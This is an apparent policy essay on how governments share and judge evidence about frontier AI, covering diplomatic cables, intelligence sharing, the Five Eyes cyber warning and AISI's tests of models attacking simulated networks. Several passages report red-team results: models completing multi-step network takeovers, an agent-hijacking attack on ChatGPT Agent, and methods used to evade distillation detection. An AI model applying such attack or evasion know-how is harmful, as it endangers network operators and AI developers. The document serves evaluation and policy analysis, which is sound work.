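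The cable was mostly advocacy, which is not a failing in itself because persuasion is one of the main purposes of a demarche. The assessment it contained was plausible but thin. Politics may also have shaped the message. President Trump was due to visit Beijing within weeks, and Uren suggests this could explain why the memorandum omitted chip export controls, which he considers the most effective tool the United States has.

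In July the State Department sent a cable that contained hardly any assessment. The United States had just lifted the order that led Anthropic to cut off its newest models worldwide, and foreign politicians were talking about an American "kill switch". According to the Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*, another Reuters report, Secretary of State Rubio told diplomats to call the kill-switch story exaggerated, promote American AI as the best available, and describe attempts to build rival systems from scratch as a waste of time and money.

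Each cable makes the other less convincing. A government that hears in April that Chinese models are risky, and in July that it should buy American models rather than build its own, will reasonably wonder whether the April warning was part of a sales campaign. In the economic model of advice in the previous section, the sender can convey less once the receiver suspects more bias. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Reuters that Washington's use of tariffs and sanctions against friendly countries had already made the pitch difficult.

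### What a technology officer adds

The State Department created its Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy in April 2022 to combine work that had been split among several offices. The bureau covered computer network security, the digital economy (including telecommunications and data rules) and online freedom. Its first permanent head, Nathaniel Fick, wanted a trained cyber and digital officer in every embassy by the end of 2024, and the department ran a short course to train them. Specialists in Washington would develop policy, and each embassy would have at least one person who understood it. The department cut the bureau's staff in 2025.

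The April cable shows why such an officer might matter. Suppose a diplomat delivers it to an official whose health ministry runs a DeepSeek model on its own computers, and the official asks whether the model is sending patient records to China. A diplomat who knows just the talking points can only promise to find out. A trained officer can explain that a model on the ministry's own hardware need not send data anywhere, so the privacy concerns about DeepSeek's app largely don't apply. Concerns about weak safeguards still apply, because those come with the model wherever it runs.

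Chinese critics say American developers do the same thing. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) accuses Washington of double standards and gives examples. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley used outputs from OpenAI's models to help build Alpaca and Vicuna. Cursor, an American coding tool, based its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and its developers acknowledged this only after outsiders found Kimi's name in the software.

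A good answer would concede part of this, since the White House memorandum accepts that distillation can be legitimate. The Cursor example is weak, because Moonshot had published K2.5 for others to build on, whereas the American complaint concerns fake accounts and closed models. Alpaca and Vicuna are closer to the disputed practice, so the officer would have to argue that its scale and concealment set it apart. Washington is supposed to supply rebuttals in the cable, but it can't foresee every example.

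Such an officer would also send back something more useful than a record that the official took note of American concerns. Washington would learn that a hospital system in the host country already depends on a Chinese model, what it uses the model for, and what would persuade the ministry to switch.

Even a well-trained officer can share only what Washington has cleared. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former leader of the State Department's AI diplomacy recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release in January 2025. The government then held the results for months because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do with them. Italy, Taiwan and Australia had all restricted DeepSeek in some way by early February, and American embassies could have offered them the test results while they were deciding.

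Vocabulary has become another problem. In September 2026, after President Trump tried to rename the technology, the State Department told diplomats in its international organisations bureau to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (ABC News, *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’*, 2026). A cable in October extended the instruction to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, with exceptions for legal language and historical records (DiMolfetta and Heckman, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, 2026).

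Researchers already use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. A foreign official who receives an American paper on the risks of "super intelligence" now can't tell from the term whether it concerns an ordinary chatbot or a system more capable than any on sale. This ambiguity is especially harmful in a trajectory assessment. An officer meeting the host official in person can quickly explain which meaning is intended, if the official thinks to ask.

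### Science attachés and science advisers

Embassies had science specialists long before they had technology officers. A science attaché traditionally reports on research in the host country, advises the ambassador on scientific questions, and helps scientists in the two countries work together. The State Department let its first group of attachés lapse in the mid-1950s, then rebuilt it after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957.

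The reporting task matters most here, and AI has made it harder. An attaché could once learn a good deal about a country's physics or medicine by reading journals and visiting universities. But the companies that hold the strongest AI models publish only part of what they know. An attaché in Washington can still read test reports and talk to academics, but will learn about an unreleased model only if somebody at the company is willing to talk.

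Advice helps the government receiving a message. If a foreign ministry gets a demarche about distillation, its attaché in Washington can ask American researchers whether the claims are sound, and the ambassador can then tell the capital how seriously to take them. This can give a ministry without technical staff the second opinion it needs within days and with little effort.

Foreign ministries need similar advice at headquarters. In 1999 a National Academy of Sciences study found that 13 of the 16 stated goals of American foreign policy involved science, technology or health. It called for an independent science adviser at the State Department, and Secretary of State Madeleine Albright created the office in 2000. Its staff study how new technologies may affect foreign policy and keep the department in touch with scientists. They also run fellowships that bring scientists and engineers into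 the department, so a diplomat drafting a cable may have a colleague who can tell a benchmark from a product demonstration.

After a second Academy study in 2015, the department gave the adviser a rank equivalent to assistant secretary. One adviser, Vaughan Turekian, helped found a network of science advisers to foreign ministers. Such a network could work well for AI assessments because the adviser who receives the evidence understands it and already works for the minister who has to act on it. Governments could then share test reports without first turning them into talking points.

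The American side of this arrangement now looks weak. Patricia Gruber, who became adviser in September 2023, left in January 2025 when the administration changed. Public lists of advisers include no permanent successor, and the post appears to have stayed vacant. Without an adviser, the department can still send messages about AI, but it lacks a senior official whose job would include checking the science in them.

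### The White House as a sender

OSTP advises the president and has no embassies. Its April memorandum was formally an instruction to other parts of the US government. Kratsios promised to share information with American companies about distillation campaigns, help them coordinate defences and develop best practices, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Foreign governments learned of this from the press, from Kratsios's post on X and, within a day, from the State Department's cable.

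Kratsios also deals with other governments in person. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, he rejected centralised international control of AI. The next month he signed technology agreements with Japan and South Korea that cover AI, and in February 2026 he led the American delegation to the summit in Delhi. A foreign minister can learn a great deal in these settings about what the White House wants, but less about what AI can do, because OSTP is a policy office that doesn't run its own tests of models.

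Statements from the White House science office are useful to foreign governments because the office is close to the president. If the president's science adviser says that Chinese models depend on distillation, other governments learn what the White House believes, which helps them predict American policy even if the belief is wrong. But they shouldn't treat the statement as an independent measurement.

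A bill in Congress could give diplomats more specific evidence to include in future messages. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require the executive branch to determine within 180 days which foreign entities had extracted capabilities from American models, and how. Congress would get a report 30 days later and annual updates for three years. The bill would also require a diplomatic strategy for working with allies. Just Security expects the process to produce findings about individual laboratories, which diplomats could hand over instead of making a general accusation. That depends on whether Congress passes the bill and how much of the evidence the agencies are willing to declassify.

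### Posting officials near the companies

Governments that want to know about AI can send their own people to where AI companies are based, rather than wait for American diplomats to contact them.

Britain's foreign and science ministries jointly run the Science and Innovation Network, which has more than 100 officers in dozens of countries. Like science attachés, the officers look for research partners, report on foreign science policy and introduce British scientists to local ones. Because the science ministry helps run the network, an officer's report on AI can go straight to a department with technical staff instead of stopping at a country desk. But an officer who also covers vaccines, fusion and space will struggle to keep up with AI, where an assessment can go out of date in months.

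Some governments appoint envoys specifically for technology. Denmark appointed the first ambassador to the technology industry, Casper Klynge, in 2017, with staff in Silicon Valley, Copenhagen and Beijing. Britain made its consul general in San Francisco, Joe White, its technology envoy to the United States in 2020. The European Union opened an office in the city in 2022. Swissnex, Switzerland's network of science and innovation offices, has been there since 2003 and works more with universities and start-ups.

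An envoy in San Francisco can learn things that don't appear in a model's published documentation. Engineers talk about which tasks they have stopped doing themselves, and former employees may describe what their old colleagues expect from the next year. These conversations can help a government decide what to ask the companies formally, though they don't replace a capability assessment. They can also help it judge where AI capabilities are heading, since the views of people who build the systems have some value even if they tend to be optimistic.

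The main weakness of sending envoys to companies is access, because a company has no duty to receive a foreign envoy and a small country offers it few customers. Klynge reportedly had trouble meeting chief executives. Envoys from large markets get better access, partly because companies want to influence those markets' laws, so the people these envoys meet are often lobbyists with a prepared message. An envoy may also come to share the companies' outlook, or appear to. Klynge left in 2020 to work for Microsoft. The move was not improper, but it would hardly have reassured officials at home who already suspected a sales pitch.

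A sensible envoy would therefore try to send home information that others can check. An envoy who hears that a model can find flaws in old government software could ask the company to test it on a copy of one such system while engineers from the envoy's country watch. Asking takes little effort, and the envoy may learn something even from a refusal, though the company may only be busy or worried about distillation.

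Hardly any of these posts are near the leading Chinese laboratories. Denmark's Beijing staff were an exception, but even they were far from DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou. Most governments therefore learn about Chinese AI from its developers' publications, their own tests of open-weight models, or American officials. The April cable went to posts around the world, and many of the foreign ministries in those capitals had no staff of their own in China who could judge whether it was right.

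## Intelligence sharing and joint public warnings

Intelligence agencies can sometimes learn things that an embassy cannot, such as how well an unreleased model did in a Chinese developer's own tests. They may intercept the company's messages or recruit an employee. Sharing the information with another government is risky, because foreign officials might leak it or work out where it came from, and the agency could then lose its source.

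### From a secret report to one that foreigners can read

When an American agency writes up such a finding, it classifies the report as confidential, secret or top secret, according to how much damage a leak could do. The agency can also require other offices to get its permission before they pass the report on or use it in their own work, a restriction called originator control. A separate marking forbids release to any foreign government, and another lists the countries that may receive the report, such as the other members of the Five Eyes.

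Analysts write a second version without the details that point to the source, so that it can reach more readers. They may put it at the end of the report, below a "tear line", so that officials can detach it and send it on. An official responsible for foreign disclosure checks the text before it goes to the named partners. A partner normally needs the originating agency's permission to share it further, so Britain would have to ask before passing an American report to Germany.

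Here is how a made-up finding might change on the way.

| Reader | What the reader sees | What the reader can no longer judge |
|---|---|---|
| A few American officials | An engineer at a named Chinese developer said on 3 May that its new model broke into a copy of a bank's network in 7 of 10 attempts, without human help | |
| More of the US government | A Chinese developer's unreleased model broke into a realistic company network in most attempts this spring | Whether the source is reliable, and which developer to watch |
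| Five Eyes partners | At least one Chinese developer probably has a model that can attack company networks unaided | How often it succeeds, and how old the information is |
| The public | AI is making attacks on companies easier | Whether such a model exists yet, and who has it |

If only a dozen people saw the result of that test, "7 of 10" might be enough to identify the engineer. But a defence ministry needs the success rate to judge whether the model is a curiosity or a weapon. The month and the analysts' level of confidence are also useful and less dangerous to share. A drafter can often keep them, and a ministry that receives a report without them should ask for them.

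Five Eyes partners often lose less than in this example, because they have shared much of their intercepted material with each other for decades. But they built that arrangement to spy on other countries, while test results on American models come from American companies with trade secrets to protect. The White House also wanted US agencies to test new models before Britain's AISI did. An ally may therefore find it easier to get American secrets about a Chinese model than about an American one.

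### The Five Eyes warning of June 2026

On 22 June, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) issued a joint public warning about frontier AI in *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a three-page statement signed by six officials.

| Country | Signatory | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Stephanie Crowe | Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| Canada | Rajiv Gupta | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security |
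| New Zealand | Catriona Robinson | National Cyber Security Centre |
| United Kingdom | Richard Horne | National Cyber Security Centre |
| United States | Nick Andersen (acting director) | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
| United States | David Imbordino | Cybersecurity directorate of the National Security Agency (NSA) |

Their main claim was a forecast that frontier models would exceed "current industry expectations" and transform both attack and defence. They added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They also wrote that AI already lets less skilled attackers do more and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack.

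They offered no evidence for this. They named no model, test or country, gave no probability, and did not explain whose expectations they meant or what exactly would happen within months. The covering note from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), was a little more specific. It referred to frontier AI's ability to find and exploit flaws at unprecedented speed and scale.

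The signatories asked company boards and executives to take responsibility for cyber risk and to give their security staff authority and money. They also listed five steps: disconnecting systems that don't need to be online, installing security updates faster, dealing with old systems that no longer get updates, tightening control over who can log in, and rehearsing for a break-in. They also urged companies to use AI to defend themselves.

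Most of this was standard advice, and the signatories themselves wrote that the steps were not new (Satter, 2026, *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber*). Such steps make sense even if the forecast is wrong, but they do little to help a government decide whether to spend billions. The Financial Times also complained that the agencies did not make clear what governments themselves were doing (Berger, 2026, *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*).

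Satter reported that around the same time CISA cut the deadline for US officials to deal with serious flaws in their networks to three days, and gave AI as the reason. A foreign ministry could learn more from this action than from the statement, because rushed repairs are expensive and CISA is unlikely to have demanded them just for show.

### What officials told reporters

Officials told the press more that week than the agencies included in their public text. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, officials said the urgency was partly due to Chinese and Japanese models, which had caught up faster than intelligence agencies anticipated. The signatories had written only that AI would surprise industry. The agencies' own surprise is more informative, because a government relying on their earlier estimates should revise its own.

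Axios' Japanese example is Fugu Ultra, made by the Tokyo company Sakana AI. Fugu Ultra passes each task to one of several publicly available models, and Sakana claims that it can match Mythos this way. Even if it can, it relies partly on American laboratories' work, so this is poor evidence that Japan can train a frontier model itself.

Two days after the warning, news organisations reported that a US official had said Mythos found flaws in classified government systems during a red-team test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). This took hours, according to Euronews' *Anthropic AI cracked classified US systems within hours, officials say* (2026). Classified systems are supposed to be among the best protected, so the result would have given the warning some of the evidence it lacked. But a foreign government would also want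 to know how serious the flaws were and how much access the testers gave the model at the start.

Officials were willing to discuss the test two days later, so secrecy alone can't explain why the agencies left it out. Perhaps the six agencies could agree only on a general text, or nobody had cleared the test for publication. Foreign governments got the most persuasive detail from unnamed officials. They could not question these officials, who may have picked the details that suited them.

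The forecast has held up fairly well, given AISI's December results on Zero Energy, its hardened test network. But the six officials' prediction was so vague that it is hard to imagine what would have proved it wrong.

### The advisory of September 2026

The NSA, CISA and FBI were far more specific when they accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. They marked their advisory "TLP:CLEAR", a standard label meaning anyone may share it, so a foreign security agency could send it to its own cloud providers the same day without US permission.

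The agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies in the State Department's April cable. They wrote that all six had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also listed the American models involved, 18 of them in Moonshot's case.

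Their account of the methods may be the most useful part for other governments. Chinese developers reportedly buy premium subscriptions in bulk, share them among teams, and hide behind resellers known as "transfer stations". When an American company blocks one route, the developers' software switches to another. They also check the quality of the answers, in case the company is deliberately feeding them bad ones. A European or Korean AI company could look for the same signs, such as a new account that immediately runs at its usage limit.

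The lists of models contain mistakes that are easy to spot. The agencies date DeepSeek's extraction to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list for that period includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic didn't release until autumn 2025. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download. These mistakes suggest that the technical checking was hasty, but they don't disprove the accusation or excuse Moonshot's alleged use of fake accounts.

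There is a larger gap in the evidence that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a company can collect a huge number of answers and still get most of its model's abilities from its own research. Account records can show what Moonshot asked Fable 5, for example, but not how much the answers improved Kimi K3. The agencies may have secret evidence about this, but a foreign reader would have to take it on trust.

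Only American agencies signed the distillation advisory, although they used it to call for information-sharing with allied nations. Foreign agencies could have vouched for the evidence by signing too. In April, CISA and partners in the UK, Germany, Japan and elsewhere had jointly issued a warning about Chinese hackers' use of hijacked devices, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). The lack of foreign signatures on the distillation advisory may mean little, since the companies that complained were all American.

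The accusation also became firmer as others repeated it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public database of AI incidents. Its entry *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026) has an AI-written summary that first attributes the claim to US agencies but then treats the "industrial-scale theft" as a fact and a violation of intellectual property rights. The agencies' summary had described broken terms of use, which is a different legal matter. The OECD warns readers not to treat such entries as its official view, but a government official in a hurry might miss that.

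### The disclosure dilemma

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) describes how governments that catch another country breaking international rules often want to reveal what they know, but worry that the evidence will expose their sources and methods. If they leave the evidence out, others may not believe them.

A small calculation shows how much persuasive power can disappear. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will be able to shut down the national power company within a year. Allied agencies then issue a general warning. The minister reckons they would be 90% likely to do so if the danger were real, but also 60% likely if it were not, because agencies prefer to be on the safe side. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, the minister's estimate should rise to

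(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%

Now suppose the agencies instead show a recorded attack on a copy of a similar network. If the minister thinks they would have such a recording with 90% probability if the danger were real, and 5% if it were not, the estimate should rise to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 82%

The numbers are invented, but a real minister might well ignore a 27% risk and act on an 82% one.

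Governments have a further reason to hold back evidence of dangerous AI capabilities, because publishing it could help attackers. A satellite photograph of a secret nuclear plant does not help anyone else build one, but a recording of an AI attack might show other attackers which flaw to use or how to prompt the model. A government could therefore have to stay vague even when its evidence comes from an ordinary laboratory test and it has no spy to protect.

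The September advisory has a mild form of this problem. The agencies explained how Chinese companies avoid detection and said that distillation makes development much faster and cheaper, which also advertised the practice to any developer that had not tried it. Similarly, Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations of nuclear weapons rules can weaken those rules, because it reveals how many countries are breaking them and makes the others feel more threatened. They argue that governments which understand this publicise violations selectively.

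Carnegie and Carson propose resolving the dilemma through an international organisation that can receive secret evidence, act on it and keep it from spreading. They studied disclosures to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and found that when the agency became better at protecting intelligence, member states shared more with it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. But states that supply the intelligence gain influence over the organisation, and outsiders can't examine the evidence behind its decisions. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, also sees risks on both sides, but considers such sharing critical to verifying arms control agreements.

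No body like the IAEA exists for AI. One could be useful to a small country, which might believe trusted inspectors who had seen evidence it could not see itself. But the IAEA can compare intelligence with what a country has declared and then send inspectors, whereas governments have not agreed on limits to AI capabilities that a company could violate. Evidence about AI would also become outdated much faster than evidence of a reactor, so a new body would probably have to start by giving advice.

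### The warning before the invasion of Ukraine

In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and Britain tried to escape the dilemma by giving allies secret briefings and publishing unusually large amounts of intelligence. In December 2021 American officials estimated that Russia had 70,000 troops near Ukraine and could deploy up to 175,000 for an offensive early in 2022. In January the two governments described Russian plans to install a friendly government in Kyiv. Britain's defence ministry later published likely invasion routes, which turned out to be right.

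Estonia's foreign intelligence service reached a similar conclusion. France and Germany also saw the troops but doubted that Vladimir Putin would use them for a full invasion. French military intelligence thought conquering Ukraine would be enormously expensive and that Russia had other options. It changed its mind only the evening before the attack. In late January Germany's intelligence chief said Russia had not yet decided whether to attack, and he was in Ukraine when the invasion began. Ukraine's President Zelensky believed Putin was bluffing and feared that talk of war would cause panic and damage the economy.

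The French were right about how much an invasion would harm Russia, but wrongly assumed that Putin would weigh that harm as they did. Britain and the United States had also made their warnings harder to believe by suggesting dates for an attack, including 16 February, that passed without one. *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that critics had used the fear of crying wolf to mock the warnings. British and American intelligence agencies were also still regaining trust after their false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

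The discouraging lesson for AI is that allies can accept the evidence and still reject the conclusion. A government may believe every AISI test result but assume that progress will soon stall, or that nobody would be reckless enough to release a dangerous model. More test results may not change its mind, so someone has to ask what it is assuming and argue about those assumptions.

The senders were also seriously wrong in expecting Kyiv to fall within days, because they overestimated Russia's army and underestimated Ukraine's. Agencies that are right about how fast AI is advancing could likewise be wrong about how much damage it will do, because that depends on how well defenders respond.

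AI is harder to warn about than the Russian invasion, though, in several ways. Commercial satellites photographed the Russian build-up, so journalists and small countries could check that part of the warning themselves, but satellite images of a data centre don't show what the models inside it can do. The invasion also proved the warning right in a single morning, and there is no such date for a forecast that AI will transform hacking within "months". Finally, the US government was warning about a rival's army, whereas many of the most capable AI systems are American products that it wants allies to buy.

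An ally with access to an AI model can check a claim about it by repeating the test on its own network, whereas allies had no comparable way to check whether the Americans had understood Putin's decision.

### What reached the rest of NATO

Only three of NATO's 32 members, the United States, Britain and Canada, belong to the Five Eyes. Sharing a secret with all of NATO is much riskier than sharing it only within the Five Eyes. If each receiving government had an independent 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of a leak would be about 4% with the four other Five Eyes countries and 27% with the 31 other NATO members. An agency therefore has reason to include less in a report for the whole alliance.

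Any classified briefings on AI that these allies received in 2026 remain secret, but the June warning and the September advisory were public. Many of the allies wanted access to the models themselves. Before NATO's July summit in Ankara, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Washington was deciding which allies got access, and that only a few countries, including Britain, had initially been able to run evaluations of Mythos. Anthropic had expanded its access programme in June to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, but the US export order then cut off everyone's access for 18 days.

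The summit offered little chance to learn more. A fuller text of *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* reports that an official expected the closing statement to mention AI and cyber security only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who used to lead NATO's cyber policy, said that allies avoid formally discussing subjects they disagree on, and predicted private conversations instead. The State Department's cyber bureau planned to send nobody because it was being reorganised. Small delegations would therefore have had to find an American who understood the tests and was allowed to discuss them.

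Tucker (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that by November OpenAI had given NATO access to its most advanced cyber security AI, and that NATO operators had built and used AI agents in an exercise with the company's help. NATO (2026) says allies met cyber industry leaders at its headquarters on 18 November to discuss keeping digital systems running when they are needed most. By December the alliance was using AI to look for weaknesses in its own systems, according to DiMolfetta and Konkel (2026), in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says*.

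If a model finds a real flaw in a NATO system, even this evidence is hard to share, because describing the flaw would help attackers until someone fixes it. A smaller member state's defence ministry may get only a summary, unless one of its own people was present.

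## Testing institutes and early access to models

A government with its own testing institute can have its staff run a model instead of relying on somebody else's summary. Britain set up AISI in 2023, and it is now part of the science ministry. Stan notes that Bloomberg calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. Most other governments have a smaller institute or none, so they depend largely on what these two publish.

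### From access to an assessment

AISI cannot order companies to hand over models, so it relies on voluntary access, sometimes under a written agreement such as the research memorandum with Google DeepMind that it lists among its recent work. CAISI's arrangements are similar. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI shortly before the executive order of June 2026, and renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and do research with the companies. But a voluntary arrangement does not oblige a company to submit every model, as AISI found in September.

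The company then gives testers a version of the model. Developers save many versions, called checkpoints, while they train and adjust a model, and the one testers receive may be weaker than the one customers eventually get. The company must also decide whether to switch off the safeguards. Tests without safeguards measure what the model can do, while tests with them measure how hard it would be for an ordinary customer to misuse it. A foreign government needs to know both, since thieves might steal the model or users might find a way around its safeguards.

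The institute designs the tests, runs them and tells the company what it found. This private report can contain details that would be dangerous to publish. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes tests that CAISI ran with AISI, after which both companies made their systems more secure. In one example from this work, OpenAI said CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent could take control of that computer about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

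A foreign ministry that used ChatGPT Agent would have wanted to know about the flaws immediately. But if CAISI had announced them before OpenAI fixed them, it would have endangered everyone else who used the product. Institutes therefore publish late or leave out some of what they know, and other governments usually see only the published part.

### Attacks on test networks, April to December 2026

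The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) simplest hacking tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden data. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, reports that Anthropic's model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. Each challenge tests a particular skill, but a real attacker may have to carry out dozens of steps on several computers.

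AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

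Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes technology that controls industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI learned little about how well it could attack the equipment. A reader who saw only "failed the industrial test" could easily have thought the test showed that the model couldn't attack such equipment.

Anthropic later supplied a newer checkpoint, and AISI reported that it did better on both ranges. By December, AISI had also tested three generations of OpenAI models.

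| Model | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | Cooling Tower | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs |
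| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts per checkpoint is a small sample. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good at The Last Ones and had nine successes between them, a split at least as uneven as six to three would still happen about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved.

The results also depend on how much computing the testers pay for. AISI let models process up to 100 million tokens in each attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. Willison (2026) quotes the writer Drew Breunig, who concluded that if spending more keeps turning up more flaws, defenders have to spend more on finding them than attackers will spend on exploiting them. A small country could plan for this only if testers published costs as well as scores.

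AISI published costs in December. Constantin reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The older GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429, more than two and a half times what its successor typically needed. A defence ministry can conclude that the cost would hardly deter anyone who had such a model without its safeguards.

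Zero Energy was also a more realistic target than the April ranges, each of which had a weak path built in for models to find. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the range as "threat-modelled", meaning its designers had worked out how attackers might get in and planned against them. Foreign officials could not have learned from a score that the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

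Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence, but it does not prove that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve runs about one time in twenty. GPT-6 Astra's figure excludes runs that did not finish, so it matters whether those runs stopped because of a technical fault or because the model was stuck.

The AI Security Institute tested three models on Zero Energy, all from OpenAI. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute says it expects to test other developers' models in future. Until it does, a government cannot tell from these results whether Anthropic's or Google's best models are more or less dangerous than OpenAI's.

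These tests have helped to settle arguments about whether Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI, a research group, recounts a sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed its launch. AISI's figures partly support the sceptics, because GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones as often as the first Mythos checkpoint did. But they also suggest that two companies had models that could take over a weakly defended network.

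Willison read the April results as backing up Anthropic's claims about how good Mythos is at finding vulnerabilities, and they partly do. AISI confirmed that the model could find and exploit flaws in its test systems, but did not report checking Anthropic's boldest claim, about every major operating system and web browser.

### Cooperation between institutes

AISI and the American institute have worked together since 2024, when they jointly tested an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025 NIST wrote that they were still working to measure AI models better and to understand what the most advanced ones can do. Other governments benefit from this work because each team can catch the other's mistakes. The teams may still make some of the same mistakes, since both can test only what the company gives them.

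A wider network, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, began in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator.

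Members have run joint tests mainly to compare their methods. American, British and Singaporean testers led the first, on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta that members could test without special access. A second test covered ten languages, and a third, in 2025, looked at AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. The testers found that seemingly small choices, such as how they worded a prompt or set up the model, could change the results. They also found that people still need to check the grades when one AI model grades another's answers.

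Two honest institutes can publish different scores for the same model if they test it with different settings. If Japan's institute reported a lower success rate than Britain's, a third government should compare their settings before concluding that either was wrong or biased. If institutes agreed on settings, their scores would be easier to compare, which would probably help a country with few technical staff more than another set of scores would.

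Chatham House proposes that middle powers build on this network by using it to share information about threats during an AI crisis and to support cross-border rapid response teams. Members could learn from the joint guidance that cyber security agencies already issue, and from groups in which companies and governments exchange warnings. Negotiating together might also help members obtain more from AI companies, which want governments to trust them and want to avoid a widespread failure of computer systems.

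The paper acknowledges that the network was not designed for political action and that the United States belongs to it "on paper". A harder problem is that most members would have little to share, because few can test frontier models early. AISI has more to share, but companies might stop giving it models if they thought confidential test results would go to nine other governments.

A more modest arrangement, in which AISI runs other countries' tests while it has access to a new model, might work better. Kenya's testers could write tasks in Swahili, for example, or Japan's could prepare a copy of a hospital network. Each country would get a result about its own systems, and the company would not have to give the model to anyone else.

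### The American framework

President Trump signed executive order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, explains how it works. Security agencies prepare classified benchmarks of models' hacking ability. The director of the NSA helps set the standard for a "covered frontier model" and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it. The government asks the developer of a covered model for up to 30 days' access before the model goes to any "trusted partners", which are organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that receive powerful models early.

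Stanciuc (2026) reported on 4 August, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, that the White House had finished the framework on schedule. Taking part is still voluntary.

The US government learns a good deal from the framework, but foreign governments learn very little. If the US government announced that a new model was covered, foreign governments would learn that the model had passed a secret threshold on a secret test. They could not repeat the test or know by how much the model had passed it.

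Liu objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and judges models against it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres with experience in AI and cyber security check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. She is writing about American policy, but foreigners would benefit too, because a bank in Warsaw or a testing institute in Seoul currently has no way of knowing how to qualify as a trusted partner.

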